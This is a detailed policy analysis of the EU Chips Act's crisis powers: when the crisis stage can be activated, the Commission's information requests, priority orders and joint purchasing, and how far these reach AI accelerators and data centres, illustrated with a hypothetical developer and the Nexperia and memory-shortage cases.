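# The crisis powers of the EU Chips Act and their reach over AI compute

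## What are the Chips Act's crisis powers, and what do they have to do with AI compute?

The EU Chips Act, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1781* (2023), is a law on the supply of semiconductors, meaning chips and the materials that go into them. It has three parts, called pillars. The first funds research and shared facilities where companies can test new designs and processes before mass production. The second encourages companies to build chip plants in the EU by offering quicker permits and a special legal status that makes national subsidies easier to justify. The third covers monitoring the chip market and responding to supply crises.

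The crisis powers apply only once the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, activates a "crisis stage". This lasts up to 12 months at first, and the Council can prolong it. During the crisis stage, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can demand information from companies in the semiconductor supply chain about their production and its bottlenecks (Article 25). It can also issue a priority-rated order, which requires a chip producer to accept an order and fill it before others (Article 26). Finally, it can act as a central purchasing body and buy chips for member states that ask it to (Article 27). Orders and purchases must serve the "critical sectors" listed in the Act's annex, which include energy, health, defence and digital infrastructure.

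The Chips Act's crisis powers, set out in Articles 23 to 27, could affect AI compute even though those articles do not mention artificial intelligence. Frontier AI projects, which train or run models at least as capable as the best existing ones, use very large numbers of chips. An authority that can decide which orders a chip plant fills first has some influence over who gets those chips. How much influence depends on which step of an AI chip's production its powers cover.

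### From chip design to data centre

Developers train and run AI models on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and some cloud companies design their own accelerators.

*Chips act 2.0* (Ragonnaud and Brévière, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, divides chipmaking into design, fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging. For an accelerator, a design company designs a circuit of many billions of transistors and sends the layout to a foundry, which makes chips for other firms. The foundry builds the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer, which takes months. Fabrication also takes most of the capital, and one advanced plant costs around $20 billion, according to the briefing. Other manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor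 fast enough to keep it busy. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory on a common base.

Nobody can train a model on the finished accelerator yet. A server maker first mounts several of them on boards with ordinary processors, network links and cooling. A data centre operator then installs thousands of these servers in a building with enough electricity to run them. A hold-up at any point delays everything after it, so a foundry with spare capacity is little help if the memory has run out. Hold-ups can occur in many places, since chipmaking draws on some 300 inputs and more than 50 classes of specialised equipment.

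Article 2 of the Chips Act defines two terms that cover different parts of this sequence. The "semiconductor supply chain" covers raw materials, manufacturing equipment, design, fabrication, testing and packaging. The "semiconductor value chain" is wider and also includes building chips into end products and recycling. A foundry, a memory maker and a packaging plant are therefore in the supply chain. Putting accelerators into servers belongs only to the value chain, and a company that only operates a data centre produces no semiconductors.

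A frontier AI project needs many accelerators because it involves so much arithmetic. In round numbers, for illustration, a training run of 10²⁷ operations on one accelerator that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would take 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years. A hundred thousand such accelerators, dividing the work perfectly, would take 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months. The largest models also do not fit in the memory of a single accelerator, and answering millions of users at once after training also takes many chips.

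A hypothetical developer helps show what the powers could do. It has 100,000 accelerators running in an EU data centre and has ordered 50,000 more. A US company designed the chips, and a foundry in Taiwan makes them. The developer already has the installed chips and can keep running them during a shortage of new ones. The ordered chips may still be half-processed wafers, or production may not have started, so another buyer could still be served first. The chips' foreign origin is realistic, because the European Commission concedes in the explanatory memorandum to *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), its proposed replacement law, that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips.

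### Who decides

In ordinary EU lawmaking, the Commission proposes a law, and the Council and the directly elected European Parliament adopt it together. For a chip crisis, however, the Commission assesses the evidence and may propose a crisis stage, and the Council decides whether to activate it. The Council decides by qualified majority, which normally means 55% of the member states representing 65% of the EU's population. If it does activate the crisis stage, the Commission chooses which tools to use. Parliament has no vote, but the Commission must report to it on the crisis at least every three months.

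The Act also created the European Semiconductor Board, which advises the Commission. Each member state has one vote, and a Commission official chairs the meetings without voting. The Commission has to consult the Board before it proposes a crisis stage and before it issues a priority-rated order, but it does not have to follow the advice. National governments thus have a decisive say over whether the emergency powers become available, but a weaker say over each use.

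### The shortage and the 2023 law

The Act was a response to the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. The shortage emerged during the COVID-19 pandemic and disrupted carmaking, energy, healthcare and consumer electronics, according to *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026), a review of the law's first three years. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan for a European chip industry in her 2021 State of the Union address, and the Commission presented its proposal in February 2022. The Commission worked so quickly that it skipped the comprehensive impact assessment that would usually accompany such a law.

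Parliament's industry committee adopted its version on 24 January 2023, according to AENEAS's *Vote in European Parliament advances progress on Chips Act* (2023). The Romanian member Dan Nica had drafted it. EUbusiness reports that the vote was 67 to one with four abstentions, and that the committee wanted a map of the supply chain's bottlenecks and a "chips diplomacy initiative" with partners such as the US and Taiwan. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council then agreed on a text. According to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2023), the Council promised in a letter of 10 May 2023 to accept that text, and Parliament adopted it on 11 July. The Act became law on 13 September 2023 and entered into force on 21 September.

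The crisis chapter changed considerably between proposal and adoption, most importantly in who can activate its powers. Article 18 of the 2022 draft, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)46* (2022) reproduces, gave that decision to the Commission.

| | Commission's draft, 2022 | Act, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who activates the crisis stage | The Commission | The Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
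| Length of the crisis stage | Whatever period the Commission specifies | At most 12 months, with the option to prolong |
| Requests for information | The Commission must make them where appropriate | The Commission may make them |
| Sectors that orders and purchases serve | The Commission may narrow them to certain critical sectors | The Commission must narrow them to critical sectors that the crisis disturbs or threatens |
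| Safeguards for a plant facing a priority-rated order | The plant may ask for a review afterwards | The Commission hears the plant first, and may use the tool only as a last resort |

The draft gave national governments some say. The Commission would have acted through an "implementing act", a decision that normally goes to a committee of member-state officials, with a faster route for urgent cases. Under the EU's usual rules for such committees, governments that dislike a measure generally have to assemble a majority against it. The Act as adopted requires a qualified majority in favour before a crisis stage can begin, so hesitant governments can stop one by not voting for it.

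According to recital 60, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, the Council should hold the power to activate the crisis stage because activation is sensitive and the measures that may follow could significantly affect private companies. Compulsory orders, to which chipmakers had their own objections, are the obvious example of such measures.

Parliament and the Council also tightened two definitions. They removed harm to "important economic sectors" in general as a ground for declaring a crisis, and they narrowed the range of products that the Commission can order or buy. The draft had included anything of strategic importance for remedying the crisis or its economic effects, but a "crisis-relevant product" in the final Act has to matter for the crucial functions of a critical sector. The draft wording would have given the Commission more room to argue that a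 scarce AI chip qualified. Anyone who wants to apply the final Act to AI compute has to start from a named sector and its needs.

The EU has been slow to prepare for using these powers in practice. According to Ragonnaud and Brévière, a 2025 report by the European Court of Auditors concluded that the crisis-response mechanisms were not yet ready for deployment. That year, the European Commission and the member states held their first simulation of a chip supply disruption. The Commission plans to follow it, by the second quarter of 2027, with a "blueprint" that sets out roles and procedures for a crisis.

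### The proposed replacement

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed to repeal the Act and replace it with a new regulation, the "Chips Act 2.0" (COM(2026) 504). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) notes that the new law would keep the three pillars, including monitoring and crisis response. The Commission says the EU depends too much on other countries for chip design and manufacture and is still badly prepared for a supply crisis, and it wants to solve both problems.

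The proposal is going through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council (European Parliament, *Chips Act 2.0*, 2026). Parliament has referred it to the industry committee, which also handled the first Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)*, 2026). The most recent official step came on 2 December 2026, when the European Committee of the Regions, an advisory body of local and regional politicians, adopted an opinion calling for simpler procedures (European Committee of the Regions, *Chips Act 2.0*). An automated tracker, BILL's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), shows a change of stage on 19 November, but it is poor evidence that either institution has finished its first reading, because one line places the file with the Council and another has it moving to Parliament.

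In a joint declaration of 24 April 2026, some weeks before the proposal appeared, Parliament, the Council and the Commission set a target of final adoption in the second quarter of 2027, as Ragonnaud and Brévière report. That would be faster than the first Act, which took about 19 months from proposal to adoption. At the same pace, the second would be adopted in January 2028. Until a new regulation takes effect, the EU would have to handle any chip crisis under Articles 23 to 27 of the 2023 Act.

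The chip market has changed since the shortage that prompted those articles. Lotito reports that in March 2025, 54 members of Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for more investment in AI chips and other semiconductors, which they thought the original proposal had not covered adequately. The European Parliamentary Research Service now expects AI-related components to make up more than 70% of the semiconductor market by 2030, and lists AI infrastructure and high-bandwidth memory among the industry's main sources of growth. In the next shortage, a hospital supplier or a grid operator could be competing with AI developers for the output of the same plants. A developer such as the one in the example could also ask for help, since digital infrastructure is a critical sector too.

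In either case the powers would redirect chips to users who need them and cannot get them, as Parliament and the Council intended. A government worried about a particular AI project might want to withhold chips from a buyer, whether or not anyone else needs them. Can the same powers be used for that?

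## When can the crisis stage be activated, and would an AI emergency qualify?

The Council had not activated the crisis stage by November 2025, according to the European Commission's evaluation of the Chips Act, which is part of its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) on the new proposal. Because Articles 22 to 24, which govern activation, have no precedents, the best guides to how they would work are their text, a 2025 rehearsal and several real disruptions that did not lead to a crisis stage.

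An AI emergency would qualify only if it led to a chip shortage that kept sectors such as health or energy from getting essential products. Other dangers from an AI system, however severe, do not meet the test.

### From the first alert to the end of the crisis stage

Articles 22 and 23 of the European Union's Chips Act lay down the following steps.

| Step | Who acts | What the step involves | Time limit |
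|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A national authority | It warns the Commission of a risk of serious disruption to chip supply | "Without undue delay" |
| Preventive action | The Commission | It calls an extraordinary meeting of the European Semiconductor Board, consults non-EU countries and asks national authorities how well prepared key chip companies are | "Without undue delay" |
| Assessment | The Commission | It checks whether the conditions for a crisis hold, and weighs the good and bad effects that a crisis stage would have | None |
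| Proposal | The Commission, after consulting the Board | It may propose a crisis stage if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" | None |
| Activation | The Council | It may activate the crisis stage by qualified majority | None for the vote; the stage lasts at most 12 months |
| Prolongation | The Council, on a Commission proposal | It may extend the stage if the conditions still hold | The Commission must assess the need before the stage expires |
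| Early end | The Council, on a Commission proposal | It may end the stage ahead of time | None |

The duty to act "without undue delay" has no fixed deadline, and the Act sets no time limit between the Commission's assessment and the Council's vote. Under the Act, the Commission "may" propose a crisis stage and the Council "may" activate it, so neither is obliged to act even if a shortage clearly meets the test.

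The Commission can start the procedure without waiting for a national authority, based on information from international partners or its own early warning indicators. Recital 48 suggests that these indicators could include longer delivery times, unusual price surges, demand forecasts, trade restrictions, accidents and attacks. A surge in orders from AI developers could therefore set off an alert, even if it never led to a crisis stage.

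At the extraordinary meeting, the Board discusses how severe the disruption is and whether to begin the activation procedure. It also considers whether member states should buy chips jointly as a precaution and talks to companies about ways to prevent a shortage. Member states would make any joint purchase themselves, under ordinary procurement rules. Companies have no new duties at this point and do not have to answer the Commission's questions.

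The Commission needs concrete and reliable evidence before it can propose a crisis stage, but under the current Act it can compel companies to provide information only after the Council has activated one. Companies hold much of this evidence, such as stock levels, spare capacity and the names of suppliers. When the Commission and the member states tried to assess the risks to the EU's supply of advanced chips through voluntary surveys, workshops and interviews, companies gave them too little information for a detailed picture, according to the main part of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). Under the 2026 proposal, the Commission could demand information as soon as there is an alert.

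The vote requires a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more states with over 35% of the population can block the decision. The same majority can extend the crisis stage. Each extension must have a fixed length, but the Act does not limit that length or the number of extensions.

When the crisis stage expires, or when the Council ends it early, all measures under Articles 25 to 27 "cease to apply immediately". Advanced chips take months to make, so a priority-rated order that the Commission issued in the eleventh month could lapse while the wafers were still in production.

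Even during the crisis stage, Article 24 allows the Commission to use each tool only where necessary to address the chip crisis, and its measures must be proportionate. The Commission must also regularly explain its reasons to Parliament and the Council.

The 2026 proposal would keep almost all of this. Its rules on alerts begin at Article 37, and its activation test is in Article 39. The proposal copies that test essentially word for word, according to Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the proposed crisis rules. The main difference before activation is that the power to demand information would apply earlier.

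### What counts as a semiconductor crisis

Article 23(1) contains two conditions, and both have to hold. It is easiest to call them the shortage condition and the critical-sector condition.

- **Shortage condition:** Something seriously disrupts the semiconductor supply chain, or seriously obstructs the chip trade inside the EU. As a result, there is a significant shortage of chips, intermediate products or materials.
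- **Critical-sector condition:** The shortages prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products that critical sectors use. The effect is bad enough to seriously harm the functioning of those sectors, given what that would mean for the EU's society, economy and security.

The shortage condition covers a fairly wide range of causes. A disruption can begin outside the EU, because the Act's definition of the supply chain has no geographical limit. It can also begin with raw materials. China, for example, began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two chipmaking materials, on 1 August 2023, and the European Commission reports that their prices rose by around 20%. A higher price alone is weak evidence of a significant shortage, though, because buyers have to be unable to get enough of the material.

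The clause on trade obstacles could matter for AI chips. In January 2025 the US government published export rules called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which it later withdrew. According to the European Commission, the rules would have split the EU's single market into two tiers and limited some member states' access to AI chips. If they had taken effect, the Commission could have argued that they were a serious obstacle to trade within the EU. It would still have needed to show that the lack of chips prevented a critical sector from getting essential products.

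This critical-sector condition is the harder one to meet, largely because of the word "prevent". A shortage that makes hospital scanners more expensive, or delays them by a few weeks, does not obviously prevent their supply. The shortage must also already be stopping deliveries or repairs. Once a crisis stage has begun, though, the Commission can use orders and purchases to help critical sectors that are only under threat.

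Annex IV lists 13 critical sectors: health, food production and distribution, drinking water, waste water, energy, transport, digital infrastructure, banking, financial market infrastructure, public administration, defence, security, and space. Parliament and the Council took most of the list from a 2022 EU directive on the resilience of critical services, and added defence and security. AI is not listed as a sector. Digital infrastructure is, but whether that would let the operator of an AI data centre request priority depends on the rules for priority orders.

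Carmaking is also missing, even though the law grew out of the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022. The European Commission puts the shortage's cost to the European car industry at over €100 billion in 2021 and 2022, and reports in its evaluation that Germany built 34% fewer cars in 2021 than in 2019. Such losses would not meet the critical-sector condition by themselves, so a case for a crisis stage would have had to rest on the shortage's effects on healthcare, energy and defence.

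The Act does not define many of the test's key terms. Freshfields lists "serious disruptions", "serious obstacles", "significant shortages", "essential products" and "serious detrimental effect", and argues that they give the Commission considerable room for interpretation. The firm also notes that the Commission needs evidence, so suspicion or a speculative risk is not enough. Both points seem right, but the vague terms give the Commission latitude only on questions of degree. It could take a generous view of how large a "significant" shortage must be, but could not call something a semiconductor crisis if there were no shortage.

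### Three invented emergencies

If a naval blockade stopped chip exports from Taiwan, the shortage condition would almost certainly be met within weeks. The European Commission reports that Taiwan makes over 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that carry out calculations, and is also an important source of older types of chip. Freshfields concludes that both conditions could arguably be met in a similar case, where a conflict, an export blockade or a natural disaster disrupts the dominant maker of leading-edge chips.

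The critical-sector condition might take longer to meet, because companies would first use up their stocks. The Commission would also have to identify the essential products that suppliers could no longer deliver or repair. It already has some evidence from an earlier risk assessment with the member states, which found that a severe shortage of advanced chips would significantly affect companies in the car, space and defence, and telecommunications sectors, according to the European Commission's evaluation. Space and defence are critical sectors, as is digital infrastructure, which includes telecommunications networks.

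The blockade would matter more to the example developer than the crisis stage, because its 50,000 accelerators on order would be stuck in Taiwan and a Council vote could not release them. Other governments would probably keep scarce chips for themselves. The European Commission considers it very likely that countries would restrict exports after, for example, an earthquake that destroyed advanced plants in Taiwan.

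Now suppose the developer starts a training run that European governments consider extremely dangerous, at a time when chips are plentiful. The shortage condition fails because there is no supply chain disruption and no shortage. The critical-sector condition also fails, even if the resulting model later shuts down power grids or hospitals, because it covers only harm that comes from a shortage. The test mentions the "security of the Union" only to describe how serious the effects of a shortage must be, so a threat to security is not a separate ground for activation.

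The answer could change if the developer bought so many chips that others could not get any, because its purchases might then contribute to a significant shortage. The argument for activating the crisis stage would still rest on the shortage, whether or not the model was dangerous.

In a third case, attackers use an AI system to break into the networks of several chip plants and stop production. Article 23(1) applies whatever the cause of a disruption, and recital 48 mentions attacks among the events the Commission could monitor. Whether the shortage condition is met therefore depends on how much production stops and for how long. Plants in the EU supply only about 22% of the chips that the EU buys as separate components, according to the European Commission, so an attack on European plants alone would leave most imports in place. It could still cause a severe shortage of particular types,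 such as the power chips and microcontrollers that European companies specialise in. An attack on memory plants in South Korea, which had about 42% of the world's memory manufacturing capacity in 2023, would do more damage to memory supply.

Whether the critical-sector condition was met would again depend on the products. The Commission would have a good case if makers of medical devices or grid equipment had used up their stocks and could not find other chips, but probably not if the plants restarted after a week. If the attackers hit hospitals and power stations directly instead of the chip plants, the harm might be far greater, but the Council could not activate the crisis stage because the harm would not come from a chip shortage.

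### Nexperia, autumn 2025

Nexperia is a Chinese-owned chipmaker headquartered in the Netherlands. Carmakers use large numbers of its simple, cheap chips, which it makes with long-established technology. Its problems in 2025, though unrelated to AI, show that a sudden disruption can cause serious economic damage without leading to a crisis stage.

On 30 September 2025, the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs issued an order about Nexperia under a national law, the Goods Availability Act. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's interests, its future as a Dutch and European company, or a value chain critical for Europe. The next day, an Amsterdam commercial court separately took interim measures about the company. China soon responded with export controls on all of Nexperia's sites in China, according to the European Commission.

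These controls were so disruptive because Nexperia processes wafers in Europe, sends them to China for packaging and then brings the finished chips back. Europe still had the plants that made the wafers, but it could no longer get the packaged chips. Customers in the EU and elsewhere faced delays and missing deliveries, and carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Commission estimates the lost output at €5 billion. China eased the restrictions in early November and shipments of available chips resumed, but problems continued. The Commission cites a *Japan Times* report from December 2025 that Honda would halt production at plants in Japan and China because of a chip shortage.

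The Commission's main institutional response was to create a Task Force on Situational Analysis within the European Semiconductor Board. Eight member states volunteered experts. According to the Commission's evaluation, they help the Commission collect and analyse evidence when a situation is developing too fast for 27 governments to coordinate, and they report to the Board. The Commission and national governments also used the Board to share information about the disruption.

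The Commission and the Council did not use the crisis stage in past disruptions. In the evaluation, the European Commission says that these disruptions did not qualify, for instance because they involved sectors outside Annex IV. This explanation fits Nexperia well. The shortage condition was arguably met, since export controls had cut off a step in the supply chain and customers were running out of chips. But most of the reported damage was in carmaking, which is not a critical sector.

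Transport, however, is a critical sector, and Article 23(1) covers repair and maintenance as well as new products. If garages had run out of parts for ambulances, buses or trains, the Commission could have argued that the shortage was keeping essential products from health or transport services. It would have needed evidence of that quickly. The Commission uses Nexperia as an example of how little authorities can see of the supply chain, and says the case showed the need to review evidence on critical sectors swiftly. The export restrictions lasted about a month, which would also have left little time to complete an assessment, consult the Board and hold a vote in the Council.

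A crisis stage might not have helped much. The missing step was packaging in China, and ordering a European plant to make more wafers would not have replaced it. Common purchasing could have given the member states more bargaining power, but only for products that critical sectors needed. China's decision to ease its restrictions ended the worst of the disruption.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

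The memory chip shortage is the closest real case to an AI-caused semiconductor crisis. It mainly affects DRAM and NAND. DRAM is the working memory that a processor uses while it runs, and the high-bandwidth memory for accelerators consists of stacked DRAM chips. NAND stores data permanently, for instance in data-centre solid-state drives.

According to the European Commission, there was a severe shortage by 2025. The price of DRAM rose steeply because demand from AI data centres exceeded what manufacturers could supply. The Commission cites February 2026 figures from IBS, a market analyst, on the share of demand for each product that supply could meet. The figures give the lowest and highest shares across the periods IBS covered.

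| Product | Share of demand that supply could meet |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | 58–72% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 56–66% |
| NAND chips | 78–85% |
| Solid-state drives | 75–82% |

AI affects other memory buyers because the same manufacturers supply everyone. These manufacturers earn more from high-bandwidth memory and server DRAM, so they have prioritized those products, which leaves less ordinary DRAM for other customers and raises its price. New supply is slow to arrive because high-bandwidth memory needs special stacking and packaging capacity as well as wafers, and most NAND plants are already close to their limits. The Commission expects the shortage to last until at least 2027.

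Data centres, AI and cloud services accounted for over 18% of Europe's chip consumption by value, and the Commission expects their share to reach about 26% by 2030. These figures cover all types of chip, so the share for memory may be higher or lower. They show that AI is still a minority of European demand, even though it has grown fast enough to disrupt a global market.

This may not meet the shortage condition. The shortage is clearly significant, with supply of some products at not much more than half of demand. It is less clear that there has been a "serious disruption in the semiconductor supply chain", because the factories are running but cannot meet demand. Article 23(1) also treats the disruption as the cause of the shortage, which suggests that a shortage alone is not enough.

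There is a reasonable argument on the other side, because manufacturers that move production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory disrupt supply for their other customers, whatever their reason. Recital 48 also lists demand forecasts and unusual price surges among the warning signs, so Parliament and the Council evidently expected that changes in demand could cause trouble. If the Commission wanted to propose a crisis stage, it could probably defend this reading, but it would have to persuade a qualified majority in the Council.

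The critical-sector condition is a bigger obstacle. The Commission describes effects on cost and security of supply for device makers and consumers, but this does not show that a critical sector cannot get essential products. In the public consultation on the new law, about 40% of participating chip users reported some kind of shortage in the previous 12 to 24 months. Companies in the medical, industrial and telecommunications sectors also gave examples of vulnerabilities in their supply chains, and participants worried especially about dependence on Asia for high-performance chips. These complaints are relevant because health and digital infrastructure are critical sectors, but they concern shortages and dependence in general. They do not establish that the lack of memory has stopped the supply of a medical device or a telephone network.

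If memory tripled in price, a manufacturer of hospital scanners would be hurt but could still build them. The Commission's case would be much stronger if the manufacturer could not get memory at any price, had used up its stock and could not redesign the product in time. On the available evidence, the memory shortage came close to meeting the shortage condition, and perhaps met it, but fell well short of the critical-sector condition.

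AI companies could themselves suffer from the shortage their demand has caused, which the European Commission warns may delay AI infrastructure and data centres.

The Commission cites the memory shortage in its case for the 2026 proposal. It points out that Europe has no significant capacity to make memory, while South Korea, China and Japan together have about 83% of the world's capacity. Europe's lack of capacity is also the main practical limit on a crisis stage. If the Council had activated one over memory, the Commission would have had no major memory plant in the EU to send an order to.

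### How ready the EU is

On 24 November 2025, a few weeks after China eased its controls on Nexperia, the Commission held a tabletop exercise in Brussels. The Commission's evaluation describes how it worked. ChipDiplo, an EU-funded consortium, wrote a fictional but plausible scenario in which disruptions at the world's chipmaking hubs caused shortages in Europe. People from all 27 member states took part, some from the European Semiconductor Board and others from the Council working group on industry. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, gave each country information about its own situation. The participants then worked through the effects on critical sectors and discussed how to respond, including with the tools in the Chips Act.

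The exercise covered the alert and preventive phase before activation, so it was a good test of whether governments could talk to each other. The Commission reports that Board members were proactive and cooperative. The exercise could not show whether a chip plant could carry out an order on time, or whether governments would vote the same way when real money was at stake. The Commission's main lesson was that decision-makers need a mandate to collect precise and reliable data, even before a crisis.

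The rest of the evaluation supports this concern. The Commission has mapped parts of the supply chain and set up a monitoring system called SCAN, which uses customs data to track dependence on particular products. In 2023 it launched an alert system for companies to report disruptions, but they have used it too little and rely on their commercial contacts for early warnings. Several member states have not submitted full lists of their key chip companies. This could cause trouble in an emergency, because the Commission is supposed to ask national authorities how well prepared those companies are.

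The Commission has shared few of its monitoring results with industry, partly for confidentiality and partly for fear that companies would rush to order extra chips and make a shortage worse. That fear is sensible, but national authorities told the Commission that companies were reluctant to take part in the monitoring because they did not know what their data was for. In the public consultation, 30% of the 96 respondents said that the monitoring and crisis part of the Act did not meet its objectives, and another 40% did not know or were not involved.

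The three crisis tools themselves were at different stages of readiness when the European Commission completed the evaluation:

- **Information requests** were ready to use.
- **Priority-rated orders** were not ready. The Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules for them, and the plants that may have to accept them will start operating only from 2028.
- **Common purchasing** was legally available, but the Commission was still working out internally how it would act as a buyer.

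If the Council had activated a crisis stage at the end of 2025, the Commission could have demanded information immediately but could not have ordered any chip plant to change its production. The European Court of Auditors' finding that the crisis mechanisms were not ready for use therefore still applied to production orders, the tool that matters most for AI compute. Companies also told the Commission that the practical steps for using the tools were unclear. The Commission replied that the steps depend on the crisis, and that in some crises neither orders nor common purchasing might be effective.

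The Commission's blueprint, planned for 2027, is meant to address some of these problems. According to the Commission, it will cover both the period before a crisis and the crisis itself. It could, for example, set target times for the assessment and the consultation of the Board, which have no deadlines in the Act, and list the evidence the Commission needs from a hospital supplier or a grid operator. However, a blueprint cannot change the conditions in Article 23(1), which the Commission has proposed to keep in the new law.

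## What can the Commission make companies disclose about chips and AI compute?

Under the current Act, the Commission can force only companies involved in making chips to answer its questions, and only during a crisis stage. It could therefore learn something about the 50,000 accelerators the example developer has on order, but very little about the 100,000 the developer already runs. The 2026 proposal would let the Commission question companies sooner and question more of them, but it is unclear whether these would include data-centre operators.

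### Voluntary requests

The European Union's Chips Act (2023) requires the Commission to study the chip sector even when there is no crisis. Under Article 19, it maps the sector's strengths, dependencies and bottlenecks, mostly from public and commercial data. If those data are not enough, it may consult the European Semiconductor Board and then ask companies on the value chain in the EU to provide information voluntarily. Under Article 20, it also monitors the market for signs of disruption, and invites chip companies, chip users in critical sectors, industry associations and other interested parties to contribute information.

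Under Article 21, national governments identify "key market actors", the companies in their territory that chip supply depends on. They consider how many EU companies rely on each one, its market share, whether its customers have alternatives and how much damage a disruption would do. They can also ask these companies for information, but answering is again voluntary.

The Commission can send a voluntary request to almost anyone, including a data-centre operator or an AI developer. It could ask the example developer how many accelerators it has ordered and when they will arrive. The developer could decline, and probably would, because delivery dates would help competitors guess when it can start its next training run. Companies gave little detail in response to the Commission's earlier surveys on advanced chips, which suggests that others would decline too.

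### Compulsory requests during a crisis stage

Once the Council has activated a crisis stage, Article 25 lets the Commission demand information about companies' "production capabilities, production capacities and current primary disruptions". Under the Act, a plant's capability means only the types of product it can make, and its capacity means only the most it can produce. The Act does not define "current primary disruptions", which presumably means whatever is currently holding up production.

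Recital 64 gives some examples of what the Commission could ask for:

- the company's usual and current stocks of crisis-relevant products
- usual and current lead times for its most common products
- the output it expects from each EU plant over the next three months
- the reasons why a plant cannot use its full capacity.

None of these examples concerns customers, so the Commission could not simply ask a chip designer for a list of its largest buyers. It might learn who they are indirectly, by asking why a hospital supplier has to wait so long for its chips. But it would have to show that it needed a customer's name to assess the crisis or choose a response, and a total for all AI customers would often be enough. Article 25 limits each request to the minimum necessary, and the Commission must consider the company's legitimate aims and the cost of finding the data.

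The Commission draws up the request with the Board and may first consult a sample of companies about the questions. The request must state its legal basis, the deadline and the possible fines. The Commission also sends a copy to the national authority of the country where the company has its production site, and that authority can ask to see the answers.

The Commission may not require companies to disclose information if doing so would be contrary to the member states' national security interests. If a European defence ministry had ordered accelerators, for example, the designer might be able to leave that order out of its answer to a request. The Act does not specify who decides whether a disclosure would harm those interests, though the government concerned would be the natural judge.

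The exception protects only member states, so a US company could not use it to protect US security interests. However, Article 25(6) exempts a company from fines if it has "sufficient reasons" for not answering, and a foreign law that forbids the disclosure might count as one. Nobody has tested this, because the Commission has never been able to send a compulsory request.

### Which companies must answer

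Article 25 covers "undertakings operating along the semiconductor supply chain" and does not specify where they must be based, but Recital 64 refers to companies "established in the Union". A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles, and the rest of Article 25 fits the narrower reading. The Commission finds the companies to contact through lists that national authorities keep of companies in their own territory. A Taiwanese foundry with no company in the EU would therefore probably not have to answer its requests.

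The Commission could still ask about that foundry. According to recital 64, a company's answers can cover stocks in plants outside the EU that it runs, hires or buys from. A US designer's EU subsidiary might have to report how many finished chips are in stock in Taiwan. If the subsidiary is only a sales office, it may not have this information, and the Act does not make clear whether the subsidiary must get it from its parent company.

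Article 25 is also limited to the supply chain, which ends with the packaged chip, and does not cover the wider value chain. Five kinds of company show what this means for AI compute.

An **accelerator designer** with an EU establishment has to answer the Commission's questions, because the definition of the supply chain includes design. It has no plant, so questions about capability and capacity would reveal little. Questions about disruptions, stocks and lead times would be more useful. The Commission could learn, for instance, that the designer's chips are waiting for memory and that a new order takes ten months. If it already knew about the example developer's order for 50,000 accelerators, it could then estimate when they would arrive.

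A **cloud company that designs its own AI chips** is in the supply chain as a designer, but its data centres are not. The Commission could ask what is delaying its chips but not how many it has installed or who rents them. If a US company in the group designs the chips and the EU subsidiary only runs data centres, the subsidiary could argue that it does not operate along the supply chain.

A **server maker** does not have to answer. The supply chain includes "assembly", but in Article 2(17) the word appears next to packaging and testing and refers to a late stage in making the chip itself. The argument that it also covers putting accelerators on boards is therefore weak. Only the definition of the value chain includes integration into end products. A server maker that also designs some of its own chips would have to answer questions about those chips.

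Article 25 does not cover a data-centre operator that only buys chips, even though the operator has the best information about the example developer's 100,000 accelerators. The operator is not even a "user of semiconductors" under the Act, because Article 2(18) limits that term to companies that make products containing chips.

An **AI developer that only rents chips** is even further from chip production. The Commission could not compel it to disclose its computing budget, its training schedule or the name of its cloud provider.

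Europe's position in the industry limits what the Commission can find out, even from companies that must answer. The EU is strong in manufacturing equipment, materials and mainstream chips such as microcontrollers. Companies in these fields could tell the Commission a lot about a shortage of car or factory chips, but designers in the US and manufacturers in Asia have most of the information about AI accelerators.

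### What the Commission may do with the answers

Under Article 32, the Commission and national authorities may use the information "only for the purposes of this Regulation" and must protect trade secrets. They can share crisis information with non-EU governments that have agreed to keep it confidential, but only in aggregated form, so that nobody can draw conclusions about a particular company.

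If the Commission's chip officials passed companies' answers to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable AI models, the information would stay within the Commission, because the AI Office is part of it. The obstacle to sharing is the purpose for which the AI Office would use the information, since the Act's general aims, set out in Article 1, are a competitive chip industry and a secure chip supply.

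Suppose the AI Office wanted to know when the example developer would receive its new accelerators, so that it could prepare to scrutinise the developer's next model. Article 32 would rule this out because the purpose has nothing to do with chip supply. The answer would be different if the AI Office's experts were helping to forecast how many chips data centres will need next year, because that forecast would help the Commission deal with the shortage.

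It is less clear whether an official who reads about a very large order may suggest that the AI Office use its own powers under the AI Act to ask the developer about its plans. The developer could argue that even this tip was a prohibited use of the information, and would have a reasonable case because Article 32 has no exception for it.

### Fines

The Commission can fine a company up to €300,000, or up to €50,000 if it is small or medium-sized, for a false, incomplete, misleading or late answer. It can do so only if the company acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and it must hear the company's side first.

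A €300,000 fine is tiny for a large chip company. A company with revenue of €100 billion a year, a round number for illustration, takes in that much about every 95 seconds. The fine also does not grow while the company does not respond, unlike the penalty for refusing a priority-rated order, which depends on turnover and accumulates daily.

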